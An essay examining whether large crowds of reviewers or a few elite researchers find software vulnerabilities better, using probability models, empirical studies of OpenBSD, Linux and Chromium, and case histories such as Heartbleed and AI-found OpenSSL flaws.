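# Crowds and elite researchers in finding software vulnerabilities

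## What "many eyes make all bugs shallow" claims

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. Both defenders, who want to repair vulnerabilities, and attackers, who want to use them, vary greatly in their ability to find them. A few elite researchers and teams find the hardest flaws, or far more flaws than others do. Can a large enough crowd of individually weaker searchers find what the best would have found? Software makers face a version of this question when they choose between hiring one specialist and inviting thousands of outsiders to look. Defenders using AI now face it too, since they can run many copies of a cheap model over the same code and hope that together they match one highly capable attacker.

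The best-known argument for crowds is Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In this sense, a deep bug takes a few months of dedicated work, while a shallow one is easy for somebody. The programmer Eric Raymond coined the law to explain the success of Linux, the operating system that volunteers built over the internet under the lead of Linus Torvalds. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) contrasts the "cathedral", where a small group works in seclusion and rarely releases a new version, and then only after long scrutiny, with the "bazaar", where developers publish unfinished versions early and often, and anyone may test them and send in repairs. Raymond first gave the essay as a talk in May 1997, and O'Reilly published it in a book in 1999.

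### Noticing, understanding and fixing

The slogan is an informal version of a more careful claim that Raymond made just before it, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. He wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon characterise almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious, whereas the slogan omits the "almost" and covers all bugs.

Both versions combine three claims: that someone will notice a problem, someone will work out its cause, and someone will see how to fix it. Torvalds objected to an early wording for this reason. He told Raymond that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". In his earlier text, Raymond replied only that both tend to happen quickly, but in the later text he called the correction important.

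Even so, most of the essay deals with problems that have already come to light. Raymond relied on ordinary use to reveal them, since more users put a program under more kinds of stress and so expose more of its failures. He then explains why a crowd is good at the work that follows. Adding programmers to a project normally adds talk, because N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. People who hunt bugs avoid most of this talk because they report to a small core of developers and hardly need to speak to one another. Raymond credits this point to a reader, Jeff Dutky, who put it as "debugging is parallelizable".

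Raymond came closest to claiming that numbers matter more than skill in a section he added in September 2000. A complex bug can produce several symptoms, and several paths may lead from those symptoms back to the cause. Some paths are easy to follow and others very hard, but nobody can tell in advance which are easy. Skill and familiarity with the code matter a lot for simple bugs that anyone can reproduce. For subtle bugs, success depends more on luck in choosing a path. Many people tracing at once, and stopping when one of them finds the cause, will therefore do better than a few experts working through the paths in turn, even if the experts are much more skilled on average.

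It is a good argument, but every tracer in it starts from a symptom.

### Why users do not stumble on vulnerabilities

People who cite the law in favour of open-source security usually rely on its claim about noticing bugs. For example, Microsoft's blog post *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* (2006) quoted a white paper, commissioned by the Linux company Red Hat, which argued that an operating system is more secure when its users can inspect the code, share it with experts and fix problems quickly. The blogger replied that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone does, and that Raymond's longer version of the law never mentions reading code. Microsoft had closed-source products to defend, but the blogger was right about Raymond's wording. In *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux*, written in April 2014 just after news broke of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely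 used encryption library, Steven Bellovin was still trying to "squash" the idea that open source is inherently more secure.

Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Bart Jacobs made a better case in *Increased security through open source* (2008). They argued that different users tend to find different bugs, so a project that gathers everyone's repairs in one place will remove many bugs. That fits Raymond's remark that an extra tester may not make the deepest bug any shallower but may still raise the chance that it is shallow to someone. Whether the argument applies to security depends on which bugs users are likely to come across.

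Users complain about an ordinary bug when the program crashes or prints the wrong total, but a program with a vulnerability may do everything its users want until someone exploits it. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the definition from CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities: a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system when exploited. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015), in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, describe vulnerabilities as "too much" functionality. Their example is a permissions policy that is too open, which works well for most users and would matter only to an attacker. Shin and Williams (2010), in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, similarly distinguish faults, which normal use exposes, from vulnerabilities, which attackers actively seek. A defender therefore has to think like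 an attacker to find vulnerabilities.

Ordinary faults and vulnerabilities tend to occur near each other. In the Firefox browser, where 20% of source files had a reported fault and 3% a reported vulnerability, Shin and Williams trained a statistical model to pick out faulty files from their size, complexity and history of changes. It also flagged more than 90% of the vulnerable files, but only 9% of the files it flagged as faulty had a vulnerability. Camilo and colleagues compared 374,686 bug-tracker entries with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and found only a weak association. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities for their size. Both studies could count only reported flaws, and neither shows how many searchers had looked at a file and found nothing. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a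 crowd that is good at finding one kind of flaw will be good at finding the other.

Raymond's main evidence has the same limit. He argues that if the law were false, a system as complex as the Linux kernel should have collapsed under its undiscovered deep bugs, but Linux machines ran for months or years without stopping. This is fair evidence about failures but hardly any evidence about vulnerabilities, because a machine with a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet runs just as well as one without.

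The crowd also has to read the code and have the experience to find its bugs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook by the Linux developer Paul McKenney, has a story that supports the law. McKenney posted a piece of code for review and, before he had decided how to test it, received a reply that pointed out several bugs. A reply to the repaired version pointed out more. McKenney then asks how many reviewers will really look at a given piece of code, and how many will have the experience to find its bugs. The people who replied to him knew distributed file systems, and reviewers without that background would probably not have found all the bugs.

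### From suspicion to fix or exploit

Vulnerabilities seldom cause noticeable symptoms, so people search for them deliberately. They read source code and run static analysers, programs that scan code for suspicious patterns without executing it. They also use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. These failures are symptoms, so fuzzing turns some hidden flaws into the kind Raymond had in mind. More recently, people have also given the code to an AI model inside a scaffold, software that chooses what the model reads, gives it tools and checks its answers.

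Bhuiyan, Rahman and Morrison (2020), in *Vulnerability Discovery Strategies Used in Software Projects*, found that the most common method in Eclipse and OpenStack was to inspect source code and logs, while in Chrome, Mozilla and PHP it was to construct malicious files and see how the software handled them. Skill seems to depend less on method than on experience. Daniel Votipka interviewed 25 software testers and hackers and concluded that the two groups work in similar ways but get different results, mostly because their experience differs in breadth. This could support either side. A large crowd might together have the breadth of experience that one expert has, but only if its members have seen different things.

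*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems in this field, separates the steps between suspecting a vulnerability and fixing it. Discovery yields candidates. Validation confirms or rejects each one and, for a real flaw, produces a proof, such as an input that triggers it or an exploit, which is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Someone then writes a patch and checks that it removes the cause without breaking anything else, and the people who run the software have to install it. Many candidates are false positives, reports of a vulnerability that does not exist, so the program's maintainers must also triage the reports, deciding which are real, new and serious. An attacker can skip most of these steps, because one confirmed flaw that the makers do not know about or have not yet fixed, called a zero-day, may be enough.

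Torvalds thought finding bugs was harder than fixing them, but that looks less certain in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' finds to software makers, the median wait for a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, 5 to 26% of the reports had led to a fix, compared with 58 to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes also differed in their targets and in how serious the flaws were, so the way they reported flaws cannot explain the whole gap. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that enough people will make the fix obvious, though it may be obvious to someone who lacks the time or the right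 to make it.

### What would count for and against the law

Taken literally, Linus's law is nearly impossible to refute. It does not specify how many eyeballs are enough, so a defender can blame any surviving flaw on a shortage of them. Evidence can still make the law more or less believable as a guide to security.

If many eyes find vulnerabilities, then serious ones in popular code should not last long. Old flaws are therefore evidence against the law, and much stronger evidence where qualified people had examined the code than where everyone assumed that somebody else had. Lbath and colleagues found that from July to October 2026 people reported severe vulnerabilities at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, in the Linux kernel, Windows and other software where the age of the flaw is known. Most of that rise followed the general rise in reports, and outside the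 kernel the age is known for only 2 to 3% of records. These flaws are still some evidence against the law, because a decade of use and review had left them in place. But if the searchers who found them were numerous rather than exceptional, future crowds may be able to find such flaws too.

It therefore matters who finds which vulnerabilities. If a handful of people find most of them, or most of the severe ones, that would suggest that skill is hard to replace. A long tail of people with one or two good finds each would be evidence that having many people looking matters. The richest source of data is bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports, normally only for the first report of each flaw. Their totals can mislead, because the person at the top of the table may simply work longer hours, and a hundred minor flaws may matter less than one severe one.

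A more direct test is to add searchers and see what they find. If each searcher independently has the same probability p of finding a given flaw in one attempt, the chance that at least one of n searchers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, about 69 searchers match one expert who has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, a hundred have a 63% chance, and five hundred have a better than 99% chance. When p is one in 100,000, it takes about 69,000 searchers to match the same expert. If all the searchers share a blind spot that hides the flaw, p is effectively zero for everyone and adding more of them doesn't help. Whether the law holds can therefore vary between vulnerabilities in the same file.

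Thomas Maillart and colleagues take a more hopeful view in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). They model the waiting time T for a discovery as P(T > t) = 1/t, so a tenth of flaws outlast ten units of searching, a hundredth outlast a hundred units, and the average wait is infinite. They write that the "many eyes" law "tends to hold" in the sense that there will always be more to find for anyone with the resources to look, though practice is often more complicated. The same rule is less comforting for a defender, because extra searchers keep finding flaws but never find them all.

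Protection depends on whether the crowd finds the same flaws as the attacker. A thousand repairs do little against an intruder whose one zero-day is not among them. A second, independent discovery of the same vulnerability is called rediscovery, and a bounty programme records it as a duplicate. Frequent rediscovery would support Linus's law, since it would mean that flaws do not stay known only to whoever finds them first. Rediscovery is difficult to measure because attackers do not publish the flaws they hold and defenders seldom announce the ones they missed. Cases occasionally come to light. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the PHP programming language within six weeks, and that attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy was over.

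## Early models and measurements of many reviewers, 1999 to 2013

A searcher who has probability p of finding a flaw misses it with probability 1 − p. If n such searchers are independent, so that one person's miss doesn't change the others' chances of missing it, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A crowd whose members each have probability p of finding the flaw needs n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) searchers to equal one person with an even chance of finding it. When p is small, n is close to 0.69/p, which gives the 69 searchers at p = 0.01. A searcher who is a tenth as likely to find the flaw therefore has to cost a tenth as much to be worth hiring in bulk.

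### A program with 100 flaws

Real programs have flaws of very different difficulty. Suppose a program has 100. A weak searcher has a 0.1 chance of finding each of 60 easy flaws and a 0.001 chance of finding each of 30 hard ones, and can never find the remaining 10. A strong searcher has a 0.5 chance of finding any of them. If all attempts are independent, the expected numbers of different flaws found are:

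| Attempts | Easy (of 60) | Hard (of 30) | Hidden from weak searchers (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weak | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 17 weak | 50.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50.5 |
| 100 weak | 60.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 62.9 |
| 1,000 weak | 60.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 weak | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 1 strong | 30.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 strong | 59.9 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 99.9 |

Seventeen weak attempts together find as many flaws as one strong attempt, but nearly all the flaws the weak searchers find are easy ones, while 20 of the strong searcher's 50 are not. A company that compared only the totals would miss this difference, which matters a great deal if the strong searcher is an attacker.

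The weak crowd also slows down long before it stops finding flaws. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds 16 flaws, the next 9,000 attempts add 11, and any further attempts find nothing. Someone who saw only the reports might conclude from their decline that the program was clean, even though ten flaws remained and a single strong attempt would probably find about five of them.

### When searchers miss the same things

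All of this assumes independence, which real reviewers seldom have. If ten reviewers each have a 5% chance of finding any given flaw in a program, independently of the others, together they will find about 40% of the flaws. Ten specialists could also find 5% each on average, if each had an even chance of finding any flaw in one tenth of the program and no chance elsewhere. Together they would find 50% of the flaws if they specialized in ten different parts, but only 10% if they all specialized in the same part, and a thousand more like them would find no others. The average reviewer is equally good in all three cases, so predicting how a crowd will do requires comparing which flaws its members find, not just testing them one at a time.

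Reviewers develop the same blind spots in ordinary ways. Those who took similar courses learned to recognise similar mistakes. Those who run the same static analyser get the same warnings, and it doesn't alert any of them to other flaws. Everyone may also avoid the same dull or confusing files, perhaps assuming that somebody else has read them. AI models can share errors for comparable reasons.

Reviewers may also share a habit of not thinking about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers on which issues they focus on when they review code. Although 105 of them worked on software where security matters, only 9 mentioned security. When asked about it directly, 111 said they always considered it. People tend to overstate their good habits when prompted, so the unprompted answer is probably closer to what they do. If so, doubling a project's reviewers could add very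 few people who look for vulnerabilities.

Reviewers can at least partly overcome this kind of blind spot. In a related experiment, developers reviewed code that contained a common type of vulnerability, and many who had missed it found it once warned it was there. Another 60 still could not find it. For the first group, a sentence of instruction worked where adding colleagues with the same habits would not have. The others needed more knowledge or help from someone who had it.

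### A new tester as a new environment

The specialists example also shows how a crowd whose members differ can do better than its average member would suggest. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) developed a theory of this idea. Robert Brady ran a software company, Ross Anderson was a security researcher at Cambridge and Robin Ball was a physicist. They first presented the work in May 1996, a year before Raymond's talk.

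They started from a puzzle about reliability. If a bug affects a proportion E of all possible tests, its chance of surviving t random tests is e^(−Et). When p is small, this is almost the same as (1 − p)ⁿ, with E in place of p and t in place of n. A program with one bug should therefore become reliable exponentially fast. But E. N. Adams examined the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the chance of the next test failing fell only as k/t, where k is a constant. To make such a system fail a tenth as often, its makers had to test it ten times as long.

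The two patterns fit together if a large system has very many bugs and their values of E differ enormously. Testing removes the bugs that show up often and leaves the ones that seldom do. After t tests, most bugs with E well above 1/t have gone, and most bugs with E well below 1/t are still there. Suppose the number of bugs per unit of E is k/E, which puts about as many bugs between one in a thousand and one in a hundred as between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand. Adding up what the survivors contribute gives a failure rate of

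∫ E · (k/E) · e^(−Et) dE = k/t.

Adams's data fit this spread well for the rarer bugs but had a steeper curve for the common ones. Brady and colleagues derived the k/t rule with a more general method, which treated bugs like particles in a thermal system. They acknowledged that Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in December 1996.

The same model gives the number of bugs left after t tests as roughly N₀ − k ln t, where N₀ is the starting number. Suppose a program starts with 200 bugs and k = 10. After 1,000 tests, it has about 131 bugs left and fails about once in 100 tests. After 10,000 tests, it has about 108 left and fails about once in 1,000. Users will find it ten times as reliable, even though it still has more than four fifths of the bugs that remained after the first 1,000 tests.

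So far the tests have been random, but real testers concentrate on what they expect users to do, or on the parts they know. Suppose a team spends all its tests on one tenth of a program whose parts are equally buggy. That tenth will end up as clean as if the team had run ten times as many tests across the whole program, and the other nine tenths will be as buggy as before. The team's own tests will now rarely fail, but that is a very poor guide to how often the program will fail for a customer who uses the other parts.

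Brady and colleagues wrote that this matched their experience. A debugging team usually makes rapid progress and soon reaches diminishing returns, but when the software goes to another tester, "a number of important bugs are often found quite quickly". On this view, a second tester is worth more than a second month of the first tester's time, because the newcomer has different knowledge and so a different p for each flaw. They therefore advised companies to have different testers work in parallel instead of one after another, since each would then find bugs more often. They did not account for testers finding some of the same bugs.

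I find no better theoretical argument for a crowd in this period, but its evidence is uneven.

Adams's records support the k/t rule, but the claim about new testers is based on the experience of three people. A later study of bug bounties, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, set out to test that claim. The theory is about bugs in general. Brady and colleagues said that the equations should also hold for any large enough class of bugs, such as those that could leak classified information, but they gave no figures for any such class.

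The paper takes its title from a more pessimistic part of the theory. Testing removes only the bugs that must be fixed for the tests to pass, and bugs outside the testers' focus remain until somebody uses the program differently. Natural selection similarly removes as few defects as the environment requires. The variation that remains is useful to a species, but in a program it consists of hidden bugs. Code that rarely runs is no safer for it, because testers rarely run it either. A thousand testers who all use a program like ordinary customers may therefore miss the flaws an attacker would look for.

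### How fast people found OpenBSD's flaws

If the k/t rule also holds for vulnerabilities, discoveries in old code should become rarer without ever stopping. In the early 2000s, researchers still disputed whether they became rarer at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea* (2004), could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given piece of software stays constant for long periods. Three of the four operating systems he examined, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0, showed no convincing decline. If the rate does stay constant, finding and patching vulnerabilities would hardly reduce the supply left for attackers.

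Ozment and Schechter answered with better data on a single system in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD did not improve, less careful projects presumably would not either. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code, so they went through OpenBSD's change history by hand to find when each flaw appeared and when someone reported or repaired it.

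Ozment and Schechter followed the code for seven and a half years from version 2.3, released in May 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in version 2.3. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They also tried seven standard models of how reliability grows. Only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. In that model the rate of discovery eventually falls roughly as 1/t, as it does in Brady's theory. The model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws.

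So the number of remaining flaws was falling, but slowly. Half of the original flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer because the count leaves out flaws nobody had found. That is hard to call "quickly", the word in Raymond's careful version of the law. The result doesn't favor small expert teams either. Before version 2.2, OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit and repaired many vulnerabilities without announcing them, and the 87 flaws were still there afterwards.

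The study does not measure how many people examined the software, though, which is the most important number for testing Linus's law. Ozment and Schechter pointed out that vulnerability reports do not record this, or how long those people spent or how skilled they were. Reports may become rarer because fewer flaws remain or because fewer people are looking. The number of people looking may also have differed between parts of the code. The code that first appeared in version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, against 8.6 for the original code. It included OpenSSL, an encryption library, and Ozment and Schechter suggested that such security software attracts more people looking for flaws, which would partly explain the higher figure.

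*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Because the OpenBSD decline continued over two decades, it is less likely to result from a temporary loss of interest among people searching for vulnerabilities.

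### Authors and reviewers

Other researchers did count people. Meneely and Williams (2009) asked whether having many developers makes software safer or leads to "too many cooks in the kitchen". They studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) extended the work to the PHP programming language and to Wireshark, a network traffic analyser.

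For Linux, Meneely used 16 months of records showing which files each of 557 developers had changed. He counted a file as vulnerable if it later needed a fix for a vulnerability, based on reports from 2005 to 2010. Of the files changed by nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, about 15 times the 2.9% rate among the rest. Only about 60 of the 10,454 files had that many developers, and they included less than a tenth of all the vulnerable files. But across Linux as a whole, vulnerable files had an average of 5.0 developers, compared with 2.2 for other files. Vulnerable files also had more developers on average in PHP and Wireshark.

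Meneely took this as a sign that too many eyeballs may harm security. The developers he counted, however, had each changed the file. They may have spotted flaws, as Linus's law predicts, but any change can also introduce one. The vulnerable Linux files had gone through 14.2 rounds of changes on average and the others 4.0, so the number of authors may largely reflect the amount of rewriting. Later work by Meneely and colleagues on the Apache web server is consistent with this. They traced 68 vulnerabilities back to the 124 changes that had introduced them. According to the summary in *Publications*, a list from the Rochester Institute of Technology, a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to that code.

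A second difficulty affects nearly all research of this kind. Meneely could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found. If many eyes are good at finding flaws, the files seen by the most people should have the most reported flaws, even if they started with no more than other files. The law's supporters and its critics would both expect the correlation he found, so it cannot settle the argument between them.

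In 2014 Meneely and colleagues counted reviewers instead, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities from the Chromium browser project. People found these vulnerabilities after release, so the reviewers had missed them. RIT's summary reports that files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. This comes closer to testing the law, because the reviewers' task was to look at the code. But reviewers weren't assigned at random, and a project may well send its riskiest code to more people, which could explain the result.

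The more useful finding from Chromium is that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Reviewers weren't assigned at random here either, but the bias probably runs the other way, since a sensible project would give its most dangerous files to people with security experience. That makes the result fairly good evidence that relevant experience matters more than the number of reviewers.

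Having many developers is not necessarily harmful. Meneely, Rotella and Williams followed the team behind a Cisco networking product for five years and found that quality tended to be better after periods when the team was larger or growing steadily, and to fall after periods when its growth accelerated. They measured product quality, not security, but their results suggest that some of the trouble with large groups of developers comes from newcomers arriving faster than a team can train them.

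### Thirty reviewers of one application

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. In a study published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the same small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types: cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser; cross-site request forgery, which makes a user's browser send a request the user didn't intend; and SQL injection, which lets an attacker hide database commands in ordinary input. Because everyone reviewed the same code, differences between files could not distort the comparison.

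None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence for crowds over individuals than it seems. If each reviewer had an even chance of spotting each flaw, like the strong searcher in the table above, the chance of finding all seven would be one in 128, and a group of 30 would contain nobody with a perfect score about four times in five. The same result could also come from a group that found all seven flaws between them or from one in which everybody missed the same flaw. To judge Linus's law, we need to know how much the reviewers' finds overlapped.

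More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or more effective. This seems to contradict the Chromium result, but the two studies may have measured different kinds of experience. People might learn to find vulnerabilities by helping to repair them, but not necessarily by building websites for years. Years of experience are therefore a poor guide to whom to invite into a crowd, which is a reason to invite several people.

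Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so an organiser cannot get rid of false positives just by keeping the most productive people. The problem grows with the crowd, because a small application has a limited number of real flaws, which later reviewers will mostly repeat, but people can imagine any number of false ones.

This study comes closer than any other from the period to testing the law directly, though it tests only the claim about noticing problems. Because it used one small program with familiar kinds of flaws, its results are weak evidence about a subtle flaw in an operating system, for which p may be thousands of times smaller.

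### Are four reviewers enough?

The software engineer Robert Glass had already argued in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003) that large crowds of reviewers are wasteful. He listed Linus's law among the fallacies and cited research in which the number of bugs found did not grow in proportion to the number of reviewers. The useful maximum was between two and four reviewers, and any beyond that found further bugs at a much lower rate. Petersen, in *Software Development Pages, Book Reviews Section*, stresses that Glass was saying only that nobody had evidence for Linus's law, not that open source was better or worse than its rivals.

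The detection formula supports Glass's limit of four reviewers when competent people are looking for ordinary bugs. If each reviewer has an even chance of finding a bug, the first adds 50 percentage points to the chance that someone finds it, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth about 6. Four reviewers together have a 94% chance, and a fifth would add only 3 points.

When p = 0.01, however, the fifth reviewer adds almost as much to the chance of finding the flaw as the first, and the hundredth still adds more than a third as much. A project that stops at four reviewers has less than a 4% chance of finding such a flaw. Glass's limit and Raymond's law can therefore both be right for flaws of different difficulty, as long as the reviewers do not share a blind spot.

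For hard flaws, then, the law holds only with crowds so large that few files attract them. Even in the Linux kernel, the standard example of a project with many reviewers, fewer than 1% of the files Meneely studied had nine or more people working on them over 16 months. Others may have read the files without changing anything, but nobody recorded how many.

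## Heartbleed and other flaws that went unnoticed for years

The discovery of Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, showed that software can have millions of users even though hardly anyone reads its code. The flaw was in OpenSSL, which web, email and messaging servers use to encrypt their connections.

### A missing length check

OpenSSL had a feature called the heartbeat, which let either end of a connection check that the other was still there. One side sent a short message and stated its length, and the other side sent the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the message's actual length. If a client sent a tiny message but overstated its length, the server returned the message plus whatever was next to it in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. That memory could contain passwords, private data and the secret keys with which the server proved its identity.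 The fix discarded any request whose stated length was greater than its actual length.

Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student, wrote the feature. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed it without noticing the missing check and added the feature to the code on 31 December 2011. OpenSSL released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Anyone could have read the faulty code during the two years before OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April 2014.

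*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites repaired the flaw before anyone could scan them. The upper figure assumes that nearly every site with the heartbeat feature had a faulty version. The lower figure counts only sites that ran affected server software and supported encryption standards that OpenSSL introduced in the same version as the heartbeat. At least 44 of the 100 most visited sites were vulnerable. Netcraft (2014), an internet monitoring company, surveyed encrypted sites more broadly and found the heartbeat switched on at 17.5% of them, which together had about half a million security certificates.

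Ordinary use would not have revealed the flaw, because a normal client states the true length and gets the right answer, and few people used the heartbeat at all. A server under attack kept working normally. Within a day of the announcement, attackers were trying to use Heartbleed. About a week later, intruders used it to steal keys from Community Health Systems, a US hospital chain. The theft exposed the records of 4.5 million patients.

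### Who was looking at OpenSSL

Only Henson worked on OpenSSL full time. The other three core programmers were volunteers, and Henson approved well over half of the changes to more than 450,000 lines of code. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations. A foundation connected with it also earned less than $1 million a year from consulting, but that work tended to add new features instead of maintaining old ones. The consulting may therefore have created more code to review without paying for much reviewing.

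Raymond said in an interview that for Heartbleed "there weren't any eyeballs". Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, said that the eyeballs "weren't really looking". This is a fair description of OpenSSL, and Linus's law doesn't apply to code with only one reviewer.

The reply that nobody was looking can defend the law only if there is separate evidence for it. Otherwise the law becomes impossible to refute. OpenSSL's small staff and budget provided such evidence. But accepting the reply removes much of the law's appeal. If using a program does not count as examining its code, then popularity is no reason to trust it, and users would have to find out how many people had read the code, which they can seldom do.

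Zemlin's version can at least be tested, because if it is right, paying people to look should uncover old flaws. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected open-source projects. Thirteen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, and five more soon joined. OpenSSL was among the first projects it funded. The initiative gave OpenSSL $550,000, agreed to pay for two full-time developers, and spent another $95,000 on an audit of its code.

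Some old flaws survived both the years of neglect before Heartbleed and almost twelve years of much closer attention after it. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, reported all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL repaired in January 2026 (AISLE, 2026). *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026) dates three of them to between 1998 and 2000. AISLE has a commercial interest in the claim, but the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, Tomáš Mráz, confirmed that all twelve reports came from the company.

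This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people paid to look for flaws will find them all. It fits better with the weaker claim that they find the serious flaws first, since ten of the twelve were low in severity. But one was high in severity and could let an attacker run code on a victim's machine under specific conditions.

The discovery of these flaws also resembles the pattern Brady and colleagues described in 1999, in which a new tester quickly finds what earlier ones missed. AISLE, a company using a new search method, began looking for flaws in OpenSSL only in August 2025. By its own account, which Schneier (2026) quoted with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers.

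### Two discoveries in twelve days

Two groups found Heartbleed independently. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it on 21 March 2014. Google fixed its own servers the same day and told OpenSSL on 1 April. On 2 April, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing company, found it and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. When OpenSSL's developers learned that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to release the fix.

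The timing of the two Heartbleed discoveries makes it unlikely that they came from crowd search, with many people looking and two of them succeeding. The first known discovery came 737 days after the faulty version appeared. If people had been finding the flaw at random at a steady rate of about once in 737 days, the chance of a second discovery within the next twelve days would have been about 12/737, or 1.6%. A rate based on one event is very rough, but the chance would still be small if the true rate were several times higher.

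Encryption software probably began to receive more scrutiny in early 2014. In February and March, Apple and the developers of GnuTLS, another encryption library, had to repair embarrassing flaws in how their software checked certificates. Mehta later said that such flaws had prompted a closer look at encryption software, which involved reading OpenSSL line by line. Codenomicon's engineers found Heartbleed while improving a product that tests how programs handle malformed messages, an approach similar to the fuzzing that other researchers later used to find the flaw again.

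So a few specialists had started examining OpenSSL. They used different methods, but neither method seems to have needed extraordinary ability. Durumeric and colleagues call the bug simple to understand. In this case, Zemlin seems right that OpenSSL needed more qualified people examining it, rather than a genius.

Others may have found Heartbleed earlier and kept quiet. Durumeric and colleagues saw no sign of attacks before the announcement, but the traffic records they searched came from only four sites, so a careful attacker could have escaped notice.

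Something similar happened in 2026, when several teams were using AI to search OpenSSL. Fort reports that AISLE and Anthropic found the same flaw 63 days apart. Researchers at the security company Praetorian, at Seoul National University and at the Chinese company Tencent also reported flaws that AISLE had found. Near-simultaneous discoveries may thus be better evidence of when specialists become interested in a target than of how many people have been watching it.

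### Other flaws that lasted for years

Heartbleed was young compared with some other well-known flaws.

| Flaw | Introduced | Made public | Age | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in Bash, a program that runs typed commands | 1989 | September 2014 | 25 years | Stéphane Chazelas, an IT manager | Working through how Bash accepts data from other programs |
| Dirty COW, in the Linux kernel | 2007 | October 2016 | 9 years | Phil Oester, a Linux developer | Recording an attack that used it |
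| Baron Samedit, in sudo, a tool that grants administrator rights | July 2011 | January 2021 | 9½ years | Qualys, a security company | Code audit |
| Log4Shell, in Log4j, a library that keeps logs for Java programs | 2013 | December 2021 | 8 years | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud | Not published |
| Three flaws in OpenSSL | 1998–2000 | January 2026 | At least 25 years | AISLE | AI system |

None of these flaws is known to have come to light because a user complained of a malfunction. Dirty COW comes closest, but Oester noticed an intruder rather than a malfunction. Attackers had therefore found that flaw before the people who wanted to repair it, which a defending crowd is supposed to prevent.

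Dirty COW also shows that a bug can persist even after a leading expert has noticed it. Torvalds tried to fix the underlying error in 2005, but the fix caused trouble on one type of IBM computer, so the kernel's developers undid it. The error seemed mainly theoretical at the time. Later changes to the kernel made it much easier to trigger, and neither Torvalds nor anyone else had followed up with a lasting fix.

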